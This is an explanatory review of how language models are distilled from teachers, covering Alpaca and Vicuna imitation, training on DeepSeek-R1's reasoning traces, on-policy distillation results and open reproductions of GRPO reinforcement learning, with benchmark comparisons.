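Soft distillation minimises the forward KL divergence, which heavily penalises the student for giving little probability to any output that is likely under the teacher. The reverse KL divergence penalises the student for producing outputs that are unlikely under the teacher, but barely penalises it for leaving out good ones.

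Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023), in *On-policy Distillation of Language Models*, found that small student models improved about twice as much with on-policy distillation as with older forms of distillation (2.1 times as much on summarisation, 1.7 on translation and 1.9 on arithmetic). Developers now use it widely, partly because it takes little compute. According to figures from Alibaba's Qwen team, quoted by Thinking Machines, 17,920 chip-hours of reinforcement learning raised one model's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, from 55.0% to 67.6%. On-policy distillation instead raised it to 74.4% in 1,800 chip-hours.

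The teacher has to score the tokens that the student chose, so a service that only returns text isn't enough. A customer could ask a closed model to grade whole answers, but one grade per answer is much less informative than a score for every token.

### Alpaca and Vicuna

In early 2023, cheap imitations of OpenAI's models persuaded many people that closed developers would soon have no advantage. The best known, *Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023), came from Stanford on 13 March. The Stanford team started with 175 instructions and answers written by people and prompted OpenAI's text-davinci-003 to produce more like them, which gave them 52,000 examples for less than $500. They then fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA 7B on these, which took three hours on eight chips and cost less than $100. They published the data, the recipe and the code, and planned to release the weights if Meta agreed.

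Alpaca's five student authors compared its answers with text-davinci-003's without knowing which was which, and Alpaca won 90 comparisons to 89. They acknowledged that the test was limited and that Alpaca seemed to make things up more often than the model it imitated. In one of their examples, it wrongly named Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania. They later took the public demo down, citing hosting costs and inadequate content filters.

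Researchers at several universities followed with Vicuna on 30 March. According to LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023), they fine-tuned LLaMA 13B on about 70,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had posted on the website ShareGPT. Training cost about $300, and the conversations were free. The researchers released the code and weights but not the data.

LMSYS announced that Vicuna had more than 90% of ChatGPT's quality, but described the test in an asterisked note as "a fun and non-scientific evaluation". GPT-4 had compared the two models' answers to 80 questions, scoring each answer out of ten. Vicuna's scores totaled 638, which is 92% of ChatGPT's 693. But a high percentage on this scale doesn't mean much, because in another pairing GPT-4 gave 513 points to plain LLaMA 13B, which had no chat training. LMSYS also reported that GPT-4 wasn't very good at judging mathematics and programming.

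The prices are accurate, but they cover only the last step, fine-tuning. LMSYS lists 82,000 chip-hours for training LLaMA 7B, while fine-tuning Alpaca took 24. Meta had already done nearly all the computing behind Alpaca, so the low cost reflects what LLaMA's release contributed more than how cheaply anyone could copy OpenAI.

### Copying style and copying capability

A student model can copy its teacher's style, so that its answers have the same length, layout and tone, or copy its teacher's capability, so that it gets things right that it used to get wrong. People who read only a few answers can easily confuse the two. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tried to distinguish them in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*.

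"The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs" fine-tuned three base models, GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters), LLaMA 7B and LLaMA 13B, on between 0.3 million and 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's output. Most of this data was a broad mixture of about 50,000 ShareGPT conversations, 27,000 answers from a research collection and 10,000 exchanges from chat servers. About 70 paid raters compared the imitations with ChatGPT on 255 prompts, without knowing which was which. The raters judged about 70% of the best imitation's answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better.

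Standard tests gave a very different picture. On general knowledge, trivia and programming, the broad data brought no improvement over the base model, however much of it the researchers used, and sometimes made things worse. A larger base model did improve the scores. The researchers also made a small targeted set, of 6,000 trivia questions with ChatGPT's answers, and that did help. These are the scores on Natural Questions, a trivia test on which ChatGPT scored 31:

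| Base model | No imitation | Broad data | Targeted data |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 17 | 10 | 22 |
| LLaMA 13B | 20 | 15 | 27 |

The imitations did copy ChatGPT's style almost completely. When ChatGPT answered with a list, plain LLaMA also used a list 13% of the time, the imitation trained on the most data 81%, and ChatGPT itself, asked again, 83%. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. The imitations also learned to decline some requests, as ChatGPT does, and their output became less toxic.

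Gudibande and colleagues concluded that a model gets its capabilities mainly from pretraining and that fine-tuning mostly trains it to use knowledge it already has. Open developers would therefore gain more from better base models than from more imitation data.

The trivia scores probably reflect more than knowledge. The test counts only exact matches, which favours a model trained on 6,000 short answers over one trained on chatty paragraphs. Some of the drop from 20 to 15, and some of the rise to 27, may come from the form of the answers. That would still fit the researchers' view of fine-tuning, since 6,000 questions can't have taught the model many of the facts in the test. The researchers also acknowledged that they were limited by using only simple ways of collecting data and only supervised fine-tuning.

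### How far the conclusion reaches

Later results contradict the conclusion that imitation does little for problem solving. Thinking Machines fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model on another model's answers to 400,000 prompts, mostly in mathematics and similar subjects, and the resulting model scored 60% on AIME. Those answers contained long worked solutions, unlike ChatGPT's. Newer fine-tuning sets also contain far more text. According to Lambert, Olmo 3's had 20 billion tokens, more than a hundred times the most that Gudibande and colleagues tried.

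Their point about base models has held up better. After training on the same 800,000 examples from DeepSeek's R1, Qwen2.5-7B scored 55.5% on AIME and Qwen2.5-14B scored 69.7%. Further gains also require much more data. Thinking Machines estimated that its model would need about 2 million prompts to get from 60% to 70%, five times as many as it took to reach 60%.

Their finding about facts depends on the kind of distillation. In *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge*, Tang and Yang (2026) tested this with made-up facts. Each fact was a table that turned any two digits into a third, filled in at random, so a model could only know an entry by having learned it. The skill was to combine seven lookups in a branching order, when the student had only learned to do them one after another. One teacher knew five extra tables, and another had the branching skill.

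After on-policy distillation with reverse KL, students of the skilled teacher solved 79% of problems with branching patterns that were new even to the teacher, compared with 0.7% for a control group. Students of the teacher with extra tables correctly answered only 13% of simple lookups in those tables and 0.5% of longer problems that used them. Forward KL transferred much more of the factual knowledge. On real tests, too, reverse KL raised mathematics scores by about 6.5 points but did not improve recall of recent facts.

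Fine-tuning on sampled text approximately minimizes forward KL divergence, so an outsider with only an API can pass on to a student only the facts that appear in the text. That fits what Gudibande and colleagues saw, since general chat contains few of the answers to any given trivia test. A student can also become much better at using what it already knows without learning new facts, which the distinction between style and capability leaves out. For mathematics or programming, that improvement may be most of what users want.

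Gudibande and colleagues also thought an imitation could at best roughly match its teacher. Lambert doubts this. He recalls that Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet once outperformed the larger Claude Opus, and attributes much of that to good distillation from Opus inside the company. Outsiders can't check this, but nothing in the method rules it out, particularly if the developer keeps only the teacher's best answers or adds reinforcement learning afterwards.

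### When a stronger teacher does harm

In on-policy distillation, a better teacher often fails to make a better student, although the 2023 debate assumed it would. In *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026) distilled a 7-billion-parameter model into a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had already improved through reinforcement learning. The teacher had slightly higher scores, but the student fell back to about where it had been before the reinforcement learning. Using the student's own earlier version, a much weaker teacher, had almost exactly the same effect. Both teachers came from the same training process and made nearly the same choices at each token, and the student learned those choices whether or not they were better than its own.

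In other runs, a larger teacher from the student's model family helped only a little unless it had learned something extra through reinforcement learning. When two teachers had similar scores, the student learned more from the one whose likely next tokens overlapped more with its own.

Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *When Students Fail to Learn from Teachers*, explain why overlap matters. When the student writes a token to which it gives probability *q*, one training step changes that probability roughly in proportion to

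score × *q*(1 − *q*)².

For the same score, training changes the probability of a token the student writes 33% of the time roughly a hundred times as much as that of a token it writes 0.1% of the time, and the student produces the rarer token only once in a thousand tries. If the teacher favors a token the student would almost never write, training can make the student's usual token less likely without teaching it the better one. In one pairing, the teacher gave a very low score to the student's end-of-answer marker. The student learned to avoid stopping and began to repeat itself, while its token choices still closely matched the teacher's.

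Both groups found that it helps to fine-tune the student on the teacher's text first, so that it starts out writing more like the teacher. Copying the teacher's style is therefore more useful than it was in 2023, because it can make the teacher's later corrections more effective, although it doesn't make the student more capable.

Many of those corrections are about style. *Unmasking On-Policy Distillation* (Armandpour, Ilhan and colleagues, 2026), a study from Apple, estimated for individual tokens whether the teacher's corrections made a right answer more likely. It scored the match between the corrections and what would help on a scale from −1 to 1. The average was between 0.03 and 0.06 on answers that turned out wrong, and about 0.01 on answers that turned out right. Often the teacher just gave a higher probability to "four" than to "4", or to "therefore" than to "so". No teacher was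 best for every student and task.

The students in these experiments were small, mostly under 2 billion parameters, so the failures may be rarer in models the size of Kimi K3. The makers of Qwen3, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4 all use on-policy distillation, so it evidently works at larger scale with a well-chosen teacher. Training on text from an API can also go wrong. Lambert says researchers have seen many cases where a particular teacher's answers unexpectedly made the student worse, and he considers getting this right a research problem in its own right.

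Li and colleagues found that the teacher's scores become less reliable as an attempt goes on, which makes training agents to work for hours even harder. Reinforcement learning avoids this problem by judging the result, but Lambert points out that the student has to generate the attempts itself, which takes most of the computing. A stronger model's answers can't replace those attempts.

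## Copying reasoning from released traces

DeepSeek released R1 about four months after OpenAI released o1-preview. R1 matched the finished version of o1 on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition, scoring 79.8% to o1's 79.2%. A reasoning model writes out its working, called a reasoning trace, before it answers. OpenAI showed users only a summary of o1's traces, but anyone who downloaded R1 could give it problems, save the full traces and fine-tune another model on them.

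With its paper *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek published the weights of R1 and of R1-Zero, an earlier version trained by reinforcement learning alone. It also published six smaller models, made by fine-tuning Qwen and Llama models on about 800,000 examples. It released code for running the models, but not the training code or the 800,000 examples. In a later version of the paper, DeepSeek wrote that it was releasing its training data too, but the link is a placeholder, "xxx". Other people could still make their own examples, because DeepSeek had released the weights and explained how it made the originals.

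### How to make a set of traces

The developer starts with problems whose answers a program can check, mostly in mathematics and programming. The teacher attempts each problem several times, the developer keeps the attempts that reach the right answer, and the student trains on those. DeepSeek also threw out traces that mixed languages or were hard to read. Where no simple rule could check an answer, it had its older model, V3, compare the answer with a reference solution. This produced about 600,000 reasoning examples. Another 200,000 examples covered tasks such as writing, translation and factual questions, and DeepSeek reused part of V3's fine-tuning data for them.

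Keeping only correct attempts tilts the set towards easy problems. If the teacher solves a problem with probability *p* on each try, the chance of getting at least one usable trace from *k* tries is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>.

For a problem that the teacher solves 10% of the time, four tries produce at least one usable trace 34% of the time, and sixteen tries do so 81% of the time. A developer who wants hard problems in the set has to pay for many failed attempts.

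*DeepSeek-R1* reports that the finished set had 804,745 examples averaging 5,355 tokens, or 4.3 billion tokens in total. This is nearly thirty times the most that Gudibande and colleagues tried in 2023. Mathematics and programming make up three quarters of the examples and 92% of the tokens. Creating the data took 5,000 chip-hours, which DeepSeek priced at $10,000. Someone who starts from R1's weights does not have to pay the $202,000 it cost to train R1-Zero, the further $82,000 to train R1, or the cost of pretraining V3.

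### Traces against reinforcement learning

DeepSeek tested whether a smaller model could do as well without a teacher model. It took Qwen2.5-32B, a base model from Alibaba with 32 billion parameters, and trained it with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and science problems. It fine-tuned another copy on the 800,000 examples. The fine-tuned copy scored higher on every test, including AIME 2024, where it scored 72.6 and the other copy scored 47.0.

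Far fewer traces produce most of the gain. Hu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL*, used the same base model and the 920 AIME problems from 1983 to 2023. They used R1 to generate one trace per problem and kept all of them, including the 15% with wrong answers.

| Test | Base model | Reinforcement learning | 920 traces | 800,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 16.8 | 47.0 | 61.2 | 72.6 |
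| MATH-500, competition problems | 70.1 | 91.6 | 93.8 | 94.3 |
| GPQA, graduate-level science | 34.9 | 55.0 | 60.0 | 62.1 |
| LiveCodeBench, programming contests | – | 40.2 | – | 57.2 |

The scores for the base model and the model trained on the 920 traces come from Hu and colleagues, and the others come from DeepSeek. The two groups used slightly different test settings, so gaps of a point or two are not meaningful, but the gap on AIME is much larger. Hu and colleagues also tested three models that other groups had trained from the same base model with reinforcement learning, on 8,000 to 57,000 problems each. The best scored 50.6 on AIME 2024.

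This comparison is uneven as a test of training methods, because the traces carry the results of the teacher's reinforcement learning on a base model twenty times as large. But it describes fairly well the choice that an outsider had after January 2025, and it gives a rough measure of uplift. On AIME 2024, a team with this base model reached 47.0 using DeepSeek's method and 72.6 using R1's traces. The traces therefore added about 26 points on AIME 2024, and they added about 17 on LiveCodeBench.

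That estimate assumes that nobody else would have supplied a teacher. Alibaba released an open-weight reasoning model, QwQ-32B-Preview, in November 2024, and researchers at Berkeley published Sky-T1, a student trained on its traces, ten days before R1 came out. Sky-T1 scored only 43.3, so R1 was hard to replace in early 2025. In March, Alibaba released the full QwQ-32B, which it reported was about level with R1 on AIME. From then on, a team without R1 could have used QwQ-32B's traces, unless Alibaba had needed R1 to build QwQ-32B.

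DeepSeek concluded that distillation is cheap and effective for small models, but that going beyond what existing models can do may still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

### The public reproductions

Several groups published their traces together with the code to train on them. For s1, which followed Sky-T1, a Stanford-led team collected 59,000 questions and kept 1,000 for their quality, difficulty and variety. The team also had the software append the word "Wait" when the model was about to stop early, which made it continue and raised its AIME score from 50.0 to 56.7. LIMO, from Shanghai Jiao Tong University, used 817 carefully chosen examples. Hugging Face's Open-R1 project and the academic OpenThoughts project instead set out to replace the data DeepSeek had not released, at close to its full size.

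| Model | Date | Teacher | Base model | Examples | Cost of fine-tuning | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sky-T1-32B-Preview | January 2025 | QwQ-32B-Preview | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 17,000 | under $450 | 43.3 | 82.4 |
| s1-32B | January 2025 | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 1,000 | 7 chip-hours | 56.7 | 93.0 |
| LIMO | February 2025 | R1 and others | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 817 | – | 57.1 | 94.8 |
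| OpenThinker2-32B | April 2025 | R1 | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | about 1 million | – | 76.7 | 90.8 |
| OpenR1-Distill-7B | May 2025 | R1 | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 350,000 | – | 52.7 | 89.0 |
| Student of AM-Thinking-v1 | May 2025 | AM-Thinking-v1 | Qwen2.5-32B | 1.89 million | – | 84.3 | 98.4 |

As with Alpaca, the prices leave out the base model, and Alibaba trained every base model in the table.

Some of these students came much closer to their teachers than others. Sky-T1 scored 43.3 on AIME, compared with 50.0 for QwQ-32B-Preview, but was slightly ahead on GPQA. LIMO was more than 20 points behind R1 on AIME. s1 was about three points behind Gemini, and OpenThinker2-32B was about three behind R1, a gap of roughly one problem on a 30-problem competition. AM-Thinking-v1's student came closest, at about one point behind.

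Claims that a project "matched R1" often refer to one of DeepSeek's small students. *Data Recipes for Reasoning Models*, the OpenThoughts paper, presents OpenThinker2-32B as the first model trained on public reasoning data to match DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student on standard tests such as AIME and LiveCodeBench. That student scores 7 points below R1 on AIME and 9 points below it on both GPQA and LiveCodeBench. Hugging Face's *OpenR1-Distill-7B* roughly equals DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter student on AIME, GPQA and LiveCodeBench but falls short of it on MATH-500.

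The last model in the table did reach R1's level, by copying a different teacher. *Not All Correct Answers Are Equal* had three models answer the same 1.89 million questions and trained a student on each set of answers. The best student scored 84.3 on AIME 2024, where R1 has 79.8, and 65.9 on LiveCodeBench, the same as R1. Its teacher, AM-Thinking-v1, was the smallest of the three, with 32 billion parameters. The other two were R1 and a Qwen model with 235 billion. Four months after R1's release, a student one-twentieth its size had equalled it in competition mathematics and contest programming. These scores don't show how the two models compare on other tasks.

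By 2026, much newer teacher models were free to download. *Compress-Distill* (Griot, Scotti and Abraham, 2026) collected about 283,000 correct traces from each of two such models, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120B. It then used other models to shorten the traces to between 8.6% and 21% of their original length, which reduced the training text to between 12% and 30% of its original amount. More ambitious recipes from that year, such as NVIDIA's for olympiad mathematics, fine-tune first and then apply reinforcement learning. Their final scores are higher, but they don't measure what copying contributes by itself.

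### What the student learns

Before training, Qwen2.5-32B writes about 1,150 tokens on an AIME problem and works straight through it. After training on 920 traces, it writes about 14,000 tokens and, like R1, often interrupts itself with "wait", "maybe" and "alternatively". The models trained by reinforcement learning alone almost never use "wait" or "maybe" and rarely use "alternatively".

To test whether the student had learned more than a manner of speaking, Hu and colleagues blocked it from writing such words. Its AIME 2024 score fell from 61.2 to 50.3, still three times the base model's score. The student sometimes questioned its own work in Chinese instead. It had apparently learned a habit of checking its work and changing course, which the English words usually accompany. Separating a teacher's style from its capability made sense in 2023, but it is harder here because this habit is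 partly both.

The student seems to have learned from the traces to solve problems that the base model rarely solved, not only to be more reliable on those it could already solve. Given eight tries, the base model solved 46.9% of the AIME 2024 problems at least once, while the student solved 61.2% on average in a single try. On HMMT, a harder competition, the base model solved 10.0% in eight tries and the student 34.6% in one. The comparison somewhat favors the student, because one of its attempts is longer than eight of the base model's combined.

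*Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (2026) found a more modest effect on medical questions. It sampled 64 answers per question from a model before and after distillation, and took the most common answer each time. Of 1,273 questions, 159 went from wrong to right and 40 from right to wrong. In most of the 159, the right option had already been the base model's second most common answer. The paper also found the student's written reasoning less dependable than before, although more of its answers were right. A model can easily hit the right option somewhere in 64 samples when the question is multiple-choice, whereas an AIME answer can be any whole number from 0 to 999. The two results are therefore compatible, and how much a student learns beyond choosing better among answers it could already produce probably depends on the kind of task.

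It is also unclear how accurate the reasoning in a trace has to be. *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (2025) describes an experiment in which students were trained on question-answering data with correct final answers and either correct or deliberately incorrect reasoning. Students trained on incorrect traces gave the best answers on one dataset, and those trained on correct traces did best on another. On a third, the best student had trained on no traces. These tasks were simple compared with AIME, but the results, together with the success of the 920 unfiltered traces, suggest that discarding wrong attempts matters less than DeepSeek's procedure implies.

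### Data and base model

DeepSeek's release contains a good natural experiment on base models, since DeepSeek trained all six small students on the same 800,000 examples. The examples came from an unfinished version of R1. DeepSeek also used them to fine-tune a seventh model, V3's base model, as one stage in making R1 itself. *DeepSeek-R1* includes scores from just after that stage, shown in the last row of the table.

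| Base model | AIME 2024 | GPQA | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 28.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 55.5 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.4 | 49.0 | 39.6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 72.6 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 70.0 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 base, 671B | 78.1 | 71.2 | 64.6 |

With the same training data, AIME scores differ by almost 50 points depending on the base model. Most of that difference arises below 14 billion parameters. From there to the 671-billion-parameter model, the AIME score rises by only 8 points, while GPQA rises by 12, perhaps because science questions draw more on facts that a large model can store. Despite being smaller, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model beats the 70-billion-parameter Llama model on AIME, though it loses on GPQA and ties on programming. This would make sense if Alibaba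 had put more mathematics into pretraining.

To control for model size, LIMO fine-tuned an older model of the same size, Qwen1.5-32B-Chat, on the same examples. The older model scored about 10% on AIME 2024, against 57.1% for the newer one. So about a thousand examples are enough to teach reasoning only if the base model has already learned a great deal of mathematics.

Very small students may also need different data. *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* (2025) found that small models learned better from shorter, simpler reasoning than from a strong teacher's long traces. Training a 3-billion-parameter model on a mix of long and short traces raised its scores on two mathematics tests by more than 8 points compared with training on long traces alone. DeepSeek's smallest student did learn from long traces, but it had 800,000 examples and a base model specialised in mathematics.

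The same base model, Qwen2.5-32B, scores 16.8 on AIME 2024 with no traces, 61.2 with 920, 72.6 with DeepSeek's 800,000 examples and 84.3 with 1.89 million answers from AM-Thinking-v1. The first 920 traces added 44 points, and moving to DeepSeek's 800,000 examples added 11. The change of teacher and the extra questions together added another 12. The effect of selecting examples for a small set is harder to judge. In the s1 team's experiments, training on 1,000 chosen examples gave a score of 50.0 on AIME, compared with 36.7 for 1,000 random ones, a difference of four problems. Training on all 59,000 gave 53.3, one problem more than the chosen 1,000.

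Most likely, the base model largely determines how well a student can perform, a few hundred traces are enough to bring out much of that ability, and a better teacher and more data add a smaller but worthwhile gain. These contributions can't be fully separated, because base models now pick up reasoning from other models during pretraining. DeepSeek reports that the web pages in V3's training text included many answers written by OpenAI's models, though it hadn't added them deliberately. Concerned about this, DeepSeek repeated its reinforcement learning on a Qwen model released before o1. That model reached 22.3% on AIME 2024, well above the 7.9% of Alibaba's own fine-tuned version, so reinforcement learning can work without text written by such reasoning models. Nobody has shown that 920 traces would do as much for a base model that had never seen such text.

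### How far to trust the scores

AIME has 30 problems a year, so each is worth 3.3 percentage points. A model that would solve 60% of such problems in the long run can easily score from 43% to 77% on a particular set of 30. Hugging Face averaged over 64 answers per problem to remove the luck in the model's answers, but this doesn't remove the luck in which problems the organisers set.

Differences in test settings also make scores hard to compare. DeepSeek reported 49.1 on GPQA for its 7-billion-parameter student. Hugging Face measured the same weights at 52.4, and the OpenThoughts team at about 33. A low score for this model makes a rival's improvement over it look bigger than it is. *Evaluation is All You Need* (2025) tested popular reasoning models, including R1's students, and found that small changes in settings produced large swings in scores. It asked whether settings alone could produce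 gains as large as those developers attribute to training.

The source of one widely read figure is unconfirmed for a related reason. An article from The Economist, republished by the Hindustan Times, reported that a small DeepSeek model rose from 14.6% to 45.8% on a popular mathematics test after training on 800,000 examples. It credited a study in the Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics of July 2026, without naming it. The closest match in subject is *Why Can Distillation Work with Limited Resources* (Hu, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a new version of the work on 920 traces. But its main experiment uses fewer than 920 examples, and in the 2025 version the student went from 16.8 to 61.2. DeepSeek did not report a score of 45.8 for any of its students either, though the figure may come from someone's retest of one of them. The article is certainly right that such training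 raises scores, but DeepSeek's own scores are better to cite.

Contamination, meaning test problems or close copies of them in the training data, is a more serious worry than noise. DeepSeek searched its training data for ten-word overlaps with the tests and removed about six million texts from the mathematics pretraining data alone. It acknowledges that this search can't catch paraphrases and that tests from before 2024 may be affected. Its student models also start from Qwen and Llama models, whose pretraining data other companies chose.

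The AIME of February 2025 offers a check on contamination, because Alibaba and Meta had already released those base models, and DeepSeek had released R1. On the new problems, the student trained on 920 traces scored 50.0, down from 61.2 on the 2024 ones (a second table in the same paper has 52.9). Its base model's score also fell, from 16.8 to 8.3. The traces therefore added 42 points on problems that no model could have seen and 44 on the older ones. Contamination may have inflated the scores on older tests, but it can't account for much of this gain.

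### Outside mathematics and contest programming

DeepSeek's student with 1.5 billion parameters scored 28.9 on the mathematics benchmark AIME 2024, compared with 9.3 for GPT-4o and 16.0 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, neither of which was a reasoning model. DeepSeek called it remarkable that the student did better than the best closed models, but the student scored half as much as Claude on GPQA and less than half as much on LiveCodeBench.

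Some of the gain carries over to neighbouring subjects. The 920 traces contained only AIME mathematics, yet the student's GPQA score rose from 34.9 to 60.0. About half of that rise may only reflect the base model learning to answer questions properly, because the weakest of the three reinforcement-learning models reached 48.4 on GPQA despite improving little on AIME. The remaining 12 points or so look like real transfer from mathematics to science questions.

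Even the teacher, R1, improved much less on software work than on math. From V3 to R1, the AIME 2024 score roughly doubled from 39.2 to 79.8, while the score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, rose only from 42.0 to 49.2. DeepSeek explains that it had done little reinforcement learning on software engineering because each attempt takes so long to check. The gap was more extreme for R1-Zero, which easily beat V3 on contest problems but scored 12.2 to V3's 49.6 on Aider, a test of editing code in several languages. Output format may explain some of that failure. When DeepSeek later trained on the 800,000 examples, which include program repair and web development, the Aider score of the model in development rose from 25.6 to 44.8, but its SWE-bench score changed by only one point.

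R1's traces provide little evidence about how well copying reasoning works for agents, which use tools to work through long tasks. DeepSeek reported its student models' results on mathematics, science questions and contest programming, but not on agent tasks. Nearly all of the 800,000 examples consist of one question and one answer, and DeepSeek notes that this may limit R1 in longer conversations.

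Copying is also likely to work less well on long tasks, because small differences in accuracy compound. Suppose a task takes 50 steps, any mistake ruins it, and the teacher gets each step right 99% of the time. The teacher finishes 0.99<sup>50</sup>, or 61%, of such tasks. A student that gets 98% of the steps right finishes 36%, even though the two would look almost the same on a single question. Real agents can notice and repair some of their mistakes, but a student has to learn to do this too. The traces would have to show an agent issuing a command, reading an unexpected result and trying something else. R1 couldn't use tools, so its traces contain no such examples.

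## Rebuilding the reinforcement-learning stage from published code

A team that wants its model to outperform the teacher model, or wants to train on tasks that have no good reasoning traces, has to run the reinforcement-learning stage itself. DeepSeek had described its method but did not release its training code or training problems, so other groups had to work out much of the procedure themselves.

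### How GRPO works

DeepSeek used an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which first appeared in its earlier paper DeepSeekMath, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). GRPO suits tasks whose answers a program can check. One round of training goes as follows:

1. The model writes several answers to the same problem, often 16.
2. A program scores each answer, for example 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
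3. The trainer compares each score with the average for the group.
4. The trainer adjusts the weights to make the tokens in better-than-average answers more likely and those in worse-than-average answers less likely.

The updated model then writes new answers to other problems. The result of the comparison is called the advantage. If answer *i* has the reward *r*<sub>i</sub>, its advantage is

*A*<sub>i</sub> = (*r*<sub>i</sub> − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

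Suppose the model writes four answers and only the first is right. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.433. The right answer gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong answer gets −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. If three answers were right, each of them would get only +0.58. A rare success on a hard problem therefore changes the model more than a routine success on an easy one.

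*FIPO* (2026) points out that GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage, whatever it contributed to the result. If a right answer contains a mistake that the model later corrected, training makes the mistake more likely too. An older algorithm, PPO, trains a second network to estimate at each token how well the answer is going. GRPO saves the compute that network needs but has to sample more answers per problem.

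A group in which every answer is right, or every answer is wrong, teaches the model nothing, because all the advantages are zero. *RePO* (2025) lists this as a weakness of GRPO, along with the cost of sampling so many answers. If the model solves a problem with probability *p*, the chance that a group of *G* answers is useful is

1 − *p*<sup>*G*</sup> − (1 − *p*)<sup>*G*</sup>.

If the model solves a problem 1% of the time, a group of 16 attempts is useful 15% of the time, and a group of 64 is useful 47% of the time. Most of the computing used on very hard problems is wasted.

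### Repeating DeepSeek's result

Small projects came first. *How Difficulty-Aware Staged Reinforcement Learning Enhances LLMs' Reasoning Capabilities* (2025) describes TinyZero, from UC Berkeley, as a low-cost attempt to reproduce R1-Zero's behaviour, and SimpleRL-Reason, from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, as a similar attempt with small models. Another early project, DeepScaleR, claimed to surpass o1-preview with a model of only 1.5 billion parameters, but it applied reinforcement learning to a model that had already been fine-tuned.

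DeepSeek trained Qwen2.5-32B with reinforcement learning alone and reached 47.0 on AIME 2024, a stricter target for replication. In March 2025, two groups published attempts to match this result from the same base model.

*DAPO* (2025) comes from ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong. The researchers first ran plain GRPO and reached only 30. Other teams had run into similar trouble, and the researchers suspected that the R1 paper had left out critical details. They eventually reached 50 by making five changes, one after another:

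| Change | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 30 |
| Ignore answers cut off at the length limit | 36 |
| Let unlikely tokens gain probability faster | 38 |
| Penalise answers gradually as they near the limit | 41 |
| Weight all tokens equally, in long and short answers alike | 42 |
| Replace groups that are all right or all wrong | 50 |

Before the first change, the trainer penalized cut-off answers as failures, even when the reasoning was sound. The second change loosened the clip, a safety limit that stops rewarding further movement in a token's probability once it has shifted by about 20% in one round. Under that limit, a token at 1% can rise only to about 1.2%, while a token at 90% has no effective cap, since its limit would be 108%. With plain GRPO, the model soon wrote almost the same answer every time and stopped exploring. Raising the upper limit to 28% helped prevent this. The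 smaller gains in the table may be partly luck, and all the gains depend on the order in which the team made the changes.

*Open-Reasoner-Zero* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), from the company StepFun and Tsinghua University, reached 48.1. The team used PPO, which they found was stable without special modifications as long as every token got full credit for an eventual right answer. They rewarded only correctness, not format. Small academic datasets soon stopped producing gains, so they collected about 129,000 problems. For the last 100 of 1,200 training steps, they used about 13,000 problems that the model had solved fewer than four times in 64 tries.

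Both groups dropped a commonly used penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. Otherwise they fixed different things, yet their scores were nearly the same, so it is hard to tell which of the details DeepSeek left out mattered. Several recipes may work once tuned. Both groups built on existing open training software and released their code and data.

The two papers also claim to be more efficient than DeepSeek because they needed fewer training steps (half as many for *DAPO* and a tenth as many for *Open-Reasoner-Zero*), but a step can contain any number of answers. *DAPO* used 512 answers per step, which comes to about 2.6 million over half of DeepSeek's roughly 10,000 steps, not counting the groups of answers it discarded. *Open-Reasoner-Zero* used 8,192 per step, or about 9.8 million in total, almost four times as many as *DAPO*.

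### Gains from random rewards

In mid-2025, *Spurious Rewards*, by Shao, Li and colleagues, cast doubt on what such training was teaching. When Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained using GRPO with randomly assigned rewards, its MATH-500 score rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points with correct rewards. Rewarding wrong answers raised the score by 15 points or more.

According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the debate, Llama and OLMo 2 models improved little or got worse when trained with random rewards, and Qwen's gains from such training largely vanished on AIME 2025, whose problems are newer than the model.

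*Spurious Rewards* attributes the gains to the clip. Random rewards should push each token's probability up as often as down, and these pushes would cancel out if the clip limited them equally. But for a token at 90%, the clip stops downward pushes at around 72% and has no effect on upward ones. Over many rounds, the model therefore drifts towards whatever it already does most. Qwen2.5-Math-7B has a strong habit of reasoning in computer code, which happens to help it with mathematics.

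Critics have proposed other explanations, including contamination. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B correctly completed the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. On a new test that the model couldn't have seen, only correct rewards produced stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) similarly proposes that the training switches the model from reasoning to retrieving stored answers. Another group calculated that the bias from clipping is too small to matter. It also found that random rewards improved some models outside the Qwen family, and attributed those gains to the models' general strength.

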